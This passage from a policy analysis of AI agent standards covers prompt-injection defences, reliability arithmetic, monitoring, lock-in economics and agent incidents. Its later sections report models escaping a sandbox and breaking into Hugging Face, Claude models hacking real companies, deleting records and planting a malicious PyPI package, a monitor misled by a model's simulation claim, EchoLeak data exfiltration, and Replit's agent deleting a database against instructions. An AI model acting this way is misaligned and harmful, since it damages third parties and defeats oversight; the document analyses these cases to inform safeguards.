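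A performance requirement such as "no more than 1 in 10,000" therefore needs to state how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker learns from each one. A fraudster who sends invoices to the storm fund learns only whether the fund paid, and the fund can block them after two or three odd invoices. But if the fund's agent uses a commercial model, the fraudster can buy access to the same model and practise on it without the fund seeing.

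### Limits outside the model

An older attack on databases worked much like prompt injection. A visitor typed a command into a web form where the site expected a name, and the database ran it. Programmers solved this by sending the site's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never ran the text as a command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that better detection of suspicious text had not solved the problem. Nobody has found a reliable way to make the same separation inside a language model, which processes the user's instructions and a stranger's invoice as one stream of text.

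That is the main reason why so many respondents to CAISI wanted ordinary software to check an agent's actions before they take effect.

Early results are good. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules, cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 39.9 to 1 per cent. Hossain and colleagues tried blocking any action that their monitoring software judged forbidden or couldn't assess. For one agent, this cut the share of attacks that did harm from 43.3 to 5 per cent, with little effect on normal work.

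The weakness is that researchers have mostly tested these systems on fixed attacks, and the 12 broken defences also scored well on fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adapted attack on Progent. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. This was a small test, with one weak model and one style of attack.

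The choice of outside layer also affects how useful the agent remains. CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from and limits what the agent can do with it, completed 77 per cent of a set of tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter that looks for suspicious text cut the agent's success on normal tasks from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. The filter stopped every fixed attack, but adapted attacks still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough, but a requirement to "filter malicious content" could clearly make agents much less useful.

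Limits also have to be well chosen. By June 2026, around half of Claude Code's command-line users had written standing permission rules, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Software can't reliably write the rules either. Yan had a language model label 120 tools by what they could do, such as deleting files or spending money. A ban on one kind of action, based on these labels, missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped.

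A limit does not stop mistakes that fall within it. If a deceptive invoice leads the agent to propose $450 for a $180 repair, and Ortiz approves it, the token will allow $450.

### What 99.9 per cent reliability means

Agents can also fail without being attacked. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, well above what agents offer today (Princeton University, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026).

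Such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what they count. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of finishing *n* steps correctly is *r*^*n*. For 100 steps:

- At 99 per cent per step: 0.99^100 ≈ 37%
- At 99.9 per cent per step: 0.999^100 ≈ 90%

The storm fund's agent takes 40 steps per claim and handles 400 claims a day:

| Reliability per step | Claims with no error | Claims with an error |
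|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 132 a day |
| 99.9% | 96% | 16 a day |
| 99.999% | 99.96% | 40 a year |

An agent that is 99.9 per cent reliable at each step still gets 16 claims a day wrong. To get 99.9 per cent of 100-step tasks right, it would need to be 99.999 per cent reliable at each step.

The formula understates how often agents succeed, because agents often notice and fix their own mistakes, and many wrong steps do no damage. It also treats errors as independent, but real errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads one roofer's handwriting will probably misread all of that roofer's invoices.

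Proving high reliability takes a lot of testing. The fund would need about 3,000 claims in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the agent gets at least 99.9 per cent of claims right. To be equally confident of 99.999 per cent accuracy, it would need about 300,000. That is three years of claims, and the supplier would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

A single score also leaves out a lot. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts:

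- **Consistency.** Does the agent do the same thing when somebody gives it the same claim twice?
- **Robustness.** Does it cope when the property register is slow or an invoice has an unusual layout?
- **Predictability.** Can it recognise the claims that it is likely to get wrong?
- **Safety.** How bad are its mistakes when it makes them?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable, so reliability needs separate tests. For the storm fund, predictability may matter more than a higher average score. If the agent sent its 16 doubtful claims to a clerk each day, the fund could accept a success rate of 99.9 per cent per step. If the agent paid them all without flagging any, Ortiz would have to look for 16 bad claims among 400.

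### Useful alarms

Hardly anyone disputes the need for logs. Even TechNet, which opposes premature mandates, wants developers and users of agents to build in "robust logging, monitoring, and telemetry". But Splunk, which sells monitoring software, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, and CSET all told NIST that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. How well monitoring works depends largely on how many false alarms staff have to deal with.

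The storm fund's agent takes 16,000 actions a day (400 claims × 40 steps). Anthropic measured how often its automated check wrongly blocked harmless actions by its own employees' coding agents. A quick first filter did so 8.5 per cent of the time, and the full check 0.4 per cent. If the fund's alarm system had the same rates:

- Quick filter: 16,000 × 0.085 = 1,360 false alarms a day
- Full check: 16,000 × 0.004 = 64 false alarms a day

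At 30 seconds each, checking 64 alarms a day would take staff about half an hour, while checking more than 1,320 would take over 11 hours. Even with 64 a day, someone who rarely sees a real problem may start dismissing every alarm, as people do with permission requests. A standard that requires anomaly detection but doesn't address false alarms could easily lead to a system that everybody ignores. Automated monitors also miss some harmful actions.

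Some evidence suggests that checking actions automatically reduces harm. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose between the two methods, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

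### What developers publish

Oklahoma's requirement for an agent system card depends on suppliers having test results that they are willing to share. Public evidence of this is thin. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which researchers at MIT, Cambridge and other universities published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents:

- For 25 of them, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests.
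- For 23, there was no public information about testing by outsiders.
- Of the 13 with the most autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model underneath.

Some of these developers may have run tests and kept the results private, and a government buyer can ask to see them. The counts also describe agents as of the end of 2025. Still, an agency that asks for a card today may receive one with little in it. The Frontier Model Forum said in its filing that the field needs repeatable ways to measure reliability and resistance to prompt injection, so even a conscientious supplier has no agreed test whose results it can report.

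A disclosure requirement could improve this by giving suppliers a reason to run the tests. But nobody seems to have checked whether buyers choose safer agents when they have a card to read.

### Sorting the requirements

The requirements fall into two groups. Some rest on settled practice in computer security, and others go further than the evidence does.

| Requirement | How strong the evidence is | What would settle the doubt |
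|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Settled within one organisation, but not for chains of agents from several | Try competing designs between real agencies, and check whether each one can trace a payment to a person and cut off one agent |
| Least privilege and payment limits | Settled, if people set the limits carefully | Little doubt to settle |
| Logs of actions and approvals | Settled, though common formats are unfinished | Little doubt to settle |
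| A person approves every action | Weak when there are many requests | Plant wrong requests in real work and count how many people catch |
| The agent resists hidden instructions | Weak for the model alone, promising with limits outside it | Pay skilled attackers to adapt to the whole system, and count the unauthorised payments and the normal claims that fail |
| Continuous anomaly detection | Weak | Introduce it at agencies in random order, stage harmless incidents and compare the time taken to stop them |
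| A minimum reliability score | Weak until somebody defines what it counts | Run the agent alongside clerks on several thousand claims without letting it pay |
| Agent system cards | Untested | Give cards to half of a group of buyers, and see who picks the agent that does better on a hidden set of claims |

Nobody has run a controlled trial of separate logins or payment limits for agents. The case for these controls comes from long experience with other software and from how the controls work. For example, a login without access to the payroll database can't open it, and a committee can know this without predicting what a model will do.

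Human approval is the most urgent of the doubtful requirements to test, because Oklahoma already relies on it for every payment. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is on paper. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a practical method in which the agency sends reviewers some proposals that contain a material error, and blocks them before they can take effect. The agency also records how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

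The storm fund could hide two wrong payments among Ortiz's 400 each day and compare two approval screens. It would need about 460 planted payments for each screen to tell one that lets through 32.5 per cent of bad requests from one that lets through 24.2 per cent. Hossain and colleagues had 120, so they couldn't be sure that their better screen was really better. One fund would take nearly two years to collect 920 results. Ten agencies could do it in about nine weeks, or somewhat longer in practice because the same few clerks would make many of the decisions.

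Ten agencies can combine their results only if they plant similar errors and record the outcomes in the same way, so this research needs a small standard of its own. Oklahoma could write one now and require any agency that uses human approval as a safeguard to run the test.

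## Whether early standards lock in poor designs

If a test with planted errors showed that clerks miss most bad payments, Oklahoma could rewrite its approval rule within months, but a shared identity scheme would be much harder to replace. Lock-in means that users stay with a design because switching costs too much, even if a better one exists. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens.

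### Why people stay with a worse design

Suppose agencies can choose between two identity schemes for agents. Design A is worth 10 points to each user, plus 0.1 for every other user, because a scheme is more useful when more organisations accept it. Design B is better. It is worth 14 points, plus the same 0.1 for every other user. But A came out first and already has 100 users, while B has none. A newcomer compares them:

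- Design A: 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20
- Design B: 14 + 0.1 × 0 = 14

The newcomer sensibly picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next newcomer. But if all 101 users were on B, each would get 14 + 0.1 × 100 = 24.

Once A has over 40 more users than B, every newcomer will choose it, because 40 users are worth 4 points and B is only 4 points better. A government that tells 50 agencies to use A could therefore decide which standard wins before B is finished.

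The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to David (1985) in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Then people began learning to touch-type on QWERTY. By the mid-1890s new machines no longer needed that arrangement, but the industry was settling on it anyway.

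David gives three conditions for this kind of lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** The parts have to match, like a keyboard and a typist's training.
- **Economies of scale.** Each extra QWERTY typist makes a QWERTY machine more useful to employers, and the reverse.
- **Investments that are hard to reverse.** Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain.

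Chance can decide which design gets ahead. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between two technologies, A and B, that improve as more people adopt them. If the first few people happen to prefer A, its lead can grow until even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A. The winner may not be the better technology, and nobody can predict which technology will win from ordinary facts about supply and demand.

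In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied why users don't simply agree to move. If all the users know that everyone prefers B, the first can switch and trust the others to follow. If they are unsure about each other, they may all wait, which Farrell and Saloner called "excess inertia". In the example, the first user to leave A drops from about 20 points to 14 until somebody follows. Farrell and Saloner also described the opposite mistake, in which newcomers rush to a new design and strand the people who still depend on the old one.

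A converter between the two designs can end the lock-in. If it let B's users deal with A's users and preserved 70 per cent of the benefit, a newcomer to B would get 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 21, which is more than A's 20. In this example, any converter that preserves more than 60 per cent makes B the better choice for newcomers.

### How common is lock-in?

David cautioned that one story doesn't show how common such cases are. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted the story itself. David had relied partly on US Navy tests from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days. In 1990, Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that the tests were poorly controlled and that Dvorak seemed to have been involved. A 1956 test for the General Services Administration found that retraining wasn't worth the cost.

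Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets to test whether people would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases in which they did. They concluded that the danger was "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But people in a laboratory can switch products without rewriting software or renegotiating contracts, as users of a real standard may have to.

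Margolis and Liebowitz (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, separate three things that people call lock-in. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice later, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In the third, people end up with the worse option even though they could have known about a better one and switched to it at a reasonable cost. They accept that the first two are common and argue that the third depends on implausible assumptions.

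This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks markets are full of obvious mistakes. It is less reassuring about agent standards, where the main worry is that a choice that was reasonable when made will later turn out to be inferior. If a committee chooses an identity scheme in 2026 and somebody invents a better one in 2029, the committee may have done nothing wrong, but every agency must keep using the old scheme or pay to replace it.

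The objection is also mostly about private markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, found no empirical support for claims that past decisions had locked private markets into inferior outcomes, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". A company with a better design can win customers over with discounts or a converter, but it can't do much if state law requires agencies to use its rival's design.

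Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, also considers lock-in rare, because consumers can coordinate and companies have reasons to make their products work together. Spulber thinks the network effects that could cause lock-in are confined, at most, to some electronics and to information and communications technology, which includes AI agents.

Railways are a more convincing example of lock-in than keyboards. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, reports that new lines have nearly always copied the track width of the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred another. Such lock-in can still end if enough people act together. In 1886, railways in the American South took about two days to change the width of more than 11,000 miles of track by moving one rail. The change required months of planning and the participation of every company.

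Lock-in to a clearly worse design is probably rarer than the popularity of stories about it suggests. It is most likely when many organisations would have to change at once to switch to a better design.

### What the studies of timing measure

The most relevant study of companies is a 2017 article by Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo, based on German firms' answers to a regular innovation survey. It compares how formal standards and government regulation affect innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a firm gets for its spending. According to Blind's summary in *Standards and innovation* (2022), standards had the more favourable effect in uncertain markets, and regulation did in mature ones.

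Their explanation is that regulators in an uncertain market know much less than companies do, so a compulsory rule is likely to fit badly, whereas a standard draws on what the companies know. In a settled market, established firms may have learned to use standards against their rivals.

The main text of a later evidence review, Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam (2025), in *Standards and Innovation*, agrees with Blind. However, the review's opening summary seems to reverse Blind's finding by suggesting that standards may restrict efficiency in volatile markets.

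The market for agents is extremely uncertain, so this result supports voluntary standards now and is a reason for caution about binding ones. But it doesn't show when the standards should be written, because a firm in an uncertain market may be using a twenty-year-old standard. The study also doesn't cover safety, and a rule that makes innovation slightly less efficient may be worthwhile if it stops an agent from emptying the storm fund's account.

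A study from Delft looked at timing more directly. Ortt and Egyedi, in *Do Pre-Existing Standards and Regulations Hamper or Stimulate the Development and Diffusion*, examined 50 radically new products, from dynamite and aspirin to Bluetooth and the DVD. For each one, two experts rated how many standards and regulations already existed that the product could build on. Ortt and Egyedi then compared these ratings with the length of two periods:

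- **Development**, from the invention to the first product on sale, which took about 12.5 years on average.
- **Adaptation**, from the first sale to large-scale production, which took about 7.5 years on average.

Products with more existing standards had a shorter adaptation period. The correlation was 0.30, so standards and regulations account for about 9 per cent of the variation in its length. Existing standards had no clear relationship with the length of the development period.

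The link was much stronger for products that had to work with many others. The correlation was 0.51 among the 23 products in closely connected systems, such as telephones and video recorders, and 0.08 among the other 27, such as nylon and penicillin.

Ortt and Egyedi illustrate this with two products from the 1960s. Plasma screens had few standards to build on. They went on sale after seven years but needed another 30 to reach mass production, while rival designs competed with each other and with LCD screens. Mobile telephony had many existing standards to build on. It took 21 years to go on sale, partly because the US communications regulator was slow to release radio frequencies, but then it spread immediately.

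All 50 products behind these results eventually reached large-scale production, so the sample would exclude any invention that a bad standard had stopped from getting that far. Speed also doesn't prove quality, because a poor design can spread quickly too.

The standards in the study also predated the inventions. For agents, the equivalents are OAuth and the web's encryption, not a new identity scheme from NIST. The Delft results support building on existing standards, as many respondents to CAISI wanted, more than writing new ones. Ortt and Egyedi leave the question of standardising too soon or too late to future research. A later chapter, *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation*, reports that nobody had systematically investigated the effect of timing.

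In the third study, *Success factors for standards during the technology life cycle*, van de Kaa and de Vries (2025) had experts weigh 23 factors that help a standard win, such as price, technical quality and number of users, for five phases of a technology's life. In the phase that begins with the first working prototype, the experts rated flexibility as by far the most important technical characteristic. Once rival products were competing for the market, the number of existing users and the supply of compatible products mattered more. Van de Kaa and de Vries conclude that standards written in the first two phases should leave enough room for changes.

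The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from only three experts, all academics, and one of them compared the main groups of factors inconsistently in three of the five phases. A standard can also become dominant without being good. Agents are well past the prototype phase in any case, although some parts of the technology, such as delegation between companies, are not.

None of the three studies compares early standards with late ones for the same kind of technology. As Blind points out, researchers rarely know what would have happened without a standard.

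### Three early standards that failed

In the late 1980s, formal standards bodies had high hopes for anticipatory standards, which committees write before a technology is in common use. The aim was to guide the market towards a good design before a poor one took over, according to Byrne and Golder's *The diffusion of anticipatory standards* (2002). As examples, they compare a standard for data dictionaries with OSI, the networking model that Taddei gave as a precedent for agent standards.

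In 1977, ISO started work on OSI, which was meant to let computers from any manufacturer communicate. Governments supported it strongly, and from 1990 US federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. But most of the world chose TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet, and the US government dropped its requirement in 1995.

In the two-elephants picture, OSI failed because of bad timing, but Tanenbaum's textbook also blames its technology, its first products and its politics. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because TCP/IP was early too. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published its basic design in 1974, before most people had heard of computer networks. The bigger difference was that engineers could get working TCP/IP software, often free with Unix, while OSI was complicated and its products came late.

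OSI wasted a lot of money but didn't lock anyone in. TCP/IP locked the internet into addresses that were too short, even though engineers had built and tested it before it became a standard. Its designers thought they were running an experiment in the 1970s, so they gave each address 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. The internet outgrew this limit, and engineers published a replacement, IPv6, in the 1990s, but in 2025 only about half of Google's users connected through it.

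The data dictionary standard never became widely used. A data dictionary records what an organisation's data means, for example that "claim number" in one of the storm fund's databases is the same as "case ID" in another. ISO and IEC published a 16-page framework for such dictionaries in June 1990, but software companies built their own versions, and an industry consortium later published a rival standard.

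Weak demand probably mattered more here than timing. An organisation can run its own dictionary without matching anyone else's, so few customers had a reason to insist on the standard. Even so, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Information Resource Dictionary System (IRDS) framework* (1990) is still listed as "confirmed".

In the third example, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and researchers set up in 1996, published standards for how software agents should find each other and exchange messages. A FIPA message had a type, such as "request", "inform" or "propose", so that one agent could ask for a price and another could offer one. Universities used the standards widely, and Telecom Italia built JADE, a popular free toolkit for them. Businesses mostly used ordinary web technology instead.

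Timing was a large part of FIPA's problem, since the agents of the 1990s couldn't do enough for many companies to need a common language. But the design also had a flaw that more time wouldn't have fixed. FIPA defined its messages partly by what the agents believed and intended. An agent that "informed" another of a price was supposed to believe the price was correct. Nobody outside the agent could check what it believed, so nobody could fully test whether a product followed the standard.

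FIPA also didn't stop anyone from starting over. Anthropic and Google were free to ignore its standards when they designed their protocols in 2024 and 2025, and there was no large number of FIPA agents to convert.

All three standards failed because too few people used them. A standard that nobody uses can't lock in a poor design, so the risk of lock-in comes from early standards that are widely adopted.

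### GSM, an early standard that succeeded

European telephone authorities began work on GSM, a common digital mobile standard, in 1982, almost ten years before anybody could buy a phone that used it. Engineers tested competing prototypes in Paris in 1986. The next year, operators from 13 countries promised to build networks, and the first opened in Finland in 1991. GSM then spread to most of the world. Blind credits its early adoption with speeding up mobile communication in Europe and encouraging later inventions that brought success to some European companies.

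Unlike OSI, GSM had tests of real prototypes before the choice of design, and it had committed buyers. Setting the standard early helped because it gave manufacturers one large market instead of many small ones.

Yet GSM also locked in a poor design. The network checks a phone's identity, but the phone doesn't check the network's, so criminals can set up a fake mast that nearby phones will connect to. The next generation of networks fixed this around 2000, but many phones can still fall back on GSM. Fraudsters still use fake masts to send scam messages, more than 30 years after the first GSM network opened.

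GSM is the most useful precedent for agent identity because, although it was a great success overall, its worst mistake was in how two machines verify each other's identity. A new generation with a better design fixed the mistake and could run alongside the old one. Blind notes that standards which let different generations communicate can prevent lock-in. An agent identity scheme should have a version number from the start, and a date after which agencies stop accepting the old version.

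### Which agent standards would lock in?

Waiting doesn't prevent lock-in, because a de facto standard such as MCP can spread without any formal body behind it, as QWERTY did. If governments wait for the market to settle, it may settle on a design made with little regard for what public agencies need.

MCP clearly meets David's first two conditions. An agent and a tool both have to support the protocol, and every new tool that supports it makes it more useful. MCP meets the third condition less fully. An MCP server is often a thin layer on top of an existing system, so a developer can add another layer for a rival protocol without removing the first. With coding agents, this takes much less work than it did in the days of OSI. MCP's maintainers have also made large changes to the protocol, such as deprecating the logging feature.

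Even when code is easy to rewrite, changing a standard can still require other organisations to cooperate. If the storm fund wanted every call to include the name of the person who authorised it, the fund could rewrite its own software in a day, but it would still have to persuade its suppliers to send the name and its bank to accept it.

Official documents can also spread current techniques unintentionally. Australia's agentic addendum names a current software library as an example. Nobody has to use it, but an official writing a tender in a hurry may copy the name, and bidders may see the library as the safe choice. Developers may have moved to other tools by the time the contract ends. Oklahoma's wording for tamper-evident logs is safer because it states the result first and adds "such as" before naming hash chaining. Keeping examples in a separate document that officials can update at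 any time would be safer still.

A duty to keep records or ask for approval works differently from an interface. Suppose two ways of storing logs are worth 10 and 14 points to the fund, whatever other agencies use. The fund can choose the one worth 14 even if 100 other agencies chose the worse one.

| Requirement | Who has to change if it proves wrong | Risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity scheme | Suppliers, agencies, banks and websites, at roughly the same time | High |
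| Protocol for calling tools | Both ends of each connection, though software can support two protocols at once | Moderate |
| Common log format | Each agency separately, with a converter for old records | Low to moderate |
| Duty to record who approved a payment | Each agency separately | Low |
| Daily payment limit | Somebody who can change a setting | Very low |
| A person approves every payment | Each agency separately, but the change may be unpopular | Low technically, perhaps high politically |

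The last row shows a different kind of lock-in. If Oklahoma found that approving every payment did little good, no software would stop it from dropping the rule. But the first big fraud afterwards would embarrass whoever had dropped it, and the agencies would already have hired clerks to approve payments. The rule could easily stay in force after the evidence no longer supported it. That risk is a good reason to collect the evidence early, but only a weak argument against having a rule.

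Lock-in is therefore mainly a reason for caution about interfaces, and a committee can limit the risk by keeping an interface standard small, so that it locks in fewer design choices. Agents from different companies need a common way to identify an agent, state whom it acts for and cancel its access, but each company can decide for itself how to store its keys and how its agents share out work.

### Effects on competition

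Lock-in can hurt competitors even if the chosen design is good. Wallsten and Oh Lam single out agent identity because several of the companies that answered CAISI's request were promoting their own approaches as the foundation. For example, GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a name service that ties agents to them. If NIST adopted it, GoDaddy would have the kind of lasting advantage that Wallsten and Oh Lam warn about. The proposal may still be a good one, since domain names are familiar and already work everywhere.

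They think certification schemes and a required layer of security software could become barriers to entry in the same way, but they do not predict that standards will harm competition overall. They want NIST to examine the question directly, because nearly all the filings were about threats and security controls.

Their view that no company can yet capture the standards process doesn't contradict this, since a fair process can still end with one winner. If a few companies came to dominate identity software, they would also have more influence over the next version of the standard than they had over the first.

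Blind argues that a compatibility standard can create a monopoly if patents or other rights protect it, because competitors then need the owner's permission to connect. NIST could reduce this risk by choosing only designs that anyone may use without a fee, and by adopting the IETF's requirement for two independent implementations. Better still, it could specify what an identity scheme has to prove and let agencies accept any scheme that passes the same tests. Suppliers might then have to support several schemes, so the number of accepted schemes would have to stay small.

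Separate national standards would divide the market further. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam report that international standards tend to go with more research and patenting, while national ones may slow innovation. The causation may partly run from innovation to standards, since Blind notes that more innovative countries also take a bigger part in writing them. Still, if China's Agent Interconnection Protocols and an American identity scheme don't work together, even a small company that wants to sell in both markets will have to build for both.

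## What waiting costs

Agents have already caused harm, so the effects of having no standards are a little easier to study than the effects of a bad standard, which nobody can yet measure. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The European Union also postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI, partly because the supporting standards were late.

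### Break-ins during tests

Developers usually test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the internet. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from one by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. They then got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

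The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which its first search had missed. In every case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, Claude had internet access even though the prompt said there was none. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts in its products.

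- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, although it had recognised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.
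- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

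### Failures of agents in use

Tests of models with their safeguards off don't reliably show how an agent like the storm fund's would behave. Two failures from 2025 are closer to everyday use.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security published an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's email and files. The attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. When the worker later asked a related question, Copilot read the email and put private data into the web address of an image. The worker's browser tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw before publication and said it had affected no customers.

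A month later, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin restored the data. Replit then announced that it would automatically keep customers' live databases separate from the ones its agent works on.

### What each requirement would have changed

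The table gives the likely effect of each kind of requirement if it had been in force and people had followed it.

| Requirement | The four Claude incidents | OpenAI and Hugging Face | EchoLeak | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limits on access | Prevent | Uncertain, since the models broke through one limit | Prevent, by blocking outside images | Prevent |
| Clear limits on the task | Perhaps prevent some | Uncertain | None | None, since the agent ignored one |
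| Human approval of risky actions | Perhaps prevent, if the reviewer noticed | Uncertain | None | Prevent |
| Live monitoring | Shorten | Probably shorten | Perhaps shorten | Little, since deletion is quick |
| Logging | Document | Document | Document | Document |
| A separate identity for each agent | None | None | None | Little |

The Meta and Google break-ins also happened during tests, so a check on the test network is the obvious candidate for a standard there too. But isolation can't cover every test. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access.

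The evidence on task limits is mixed. None of the four prompts stated which systems Claude could attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The wording of limits probably matters too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open, which would make the claim false, as happened here.

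Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor had plenty of time to intervene. But a requirement just to have a monitor might not have been enough. Anthropic tried several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the automated check from Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation.

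Logging didn't prevent the break-ins. Anthropic had transcripts all along, but it didn't find any of the break-ins until July, and its first search missed the set of transcripts that recorded one from January. Still, without the transcripts, Anthropic might never have found them.

A shared identity scheme for agents would have helped least in these incidents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know which model was behind it. Shared credentials would hardly have helped, because an agent that has broken out of its sandbox doesn't have to show any. Identity is also the part of an agent standard most likely to lock in a poor design, so these incidents are a weak reason to rush it.

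EchoLeak suggests that early standards may underrate the risk of agents that can only read data. Oklahoma would probably put an assistant that only finds and summarises information at level 0 or 1, where agencies need neither a threat model nor continuous monitoring. Yet Copilot could leak a company's secrets even if it had no permission to change anything.

### What counts as an incident

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The federal wording, "without lawful authority", badly fits both Replit's agent and the one that deleted too many emails. Replit's agent had a valid login and was working for the person whose data it deleted.

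The gap is narrower than this suggests, because the definition also covers violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. If the storm fund had a written policy that its agent must never delete records, a deletion would count as an incident even though the agent had a valid login. Without such a policy, the agent would have no rule to violate.

In October NIST, NSA and CISA added the "control incident", in which an agent gets round its operator's controls through significant actions that nobody instructed. The control can be an implicit policy, and the harm doesn't have to reach anyone outside. The agencies explain that the agent is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both:

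| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 breaks into a security company | Yes | Yes |
| The storm fund's agent gets round the approval step and pays $480 | Yes, if the fund considers it significant | Only if it broke a security policy, for example |
| EchoLeak, if an attacker had used it on a real company | No, because the attacker gave the instruction | Yes |

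A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. For example, the storm fund might discover that somebody had switched off the agent's payment limit for a week, though the agent never exceeded it.

This definition is useful, but an organisation can't use it to classify an event until it knows the cause. If the fund's agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the fund has to find out whether the agent misbehaved or obeyed hidden text, which can take a while. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it had relied too much on the models' own statements about their beliefs.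 A reporting standard should therefore collect the facts first and let organisations correct the stated cause later.

### Who gets told

The last three of the October practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly (Hale 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). Anthropic had done at least two of these before the practices existed. It began its search on Thursday 23 July, found three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations the following Monday and published its report three days later.

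A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have made almost no difference, because the delay came before discovery. The oldest of those three incidents dated from April. A duty to search test records every week could have shortened the delay by about three months. Earlier notice would have mattered to the victims, because the two that Anthropic reached at first had noticed nothing.

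Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The practices do include notifying affected parties and opening a channel for outside reports, but they are voluntary, so a victim can't insist on either. Most also concern the organisation that runs the agent, and a victim that hasn't noticed the attack depends on that organisation to find and disclose it.

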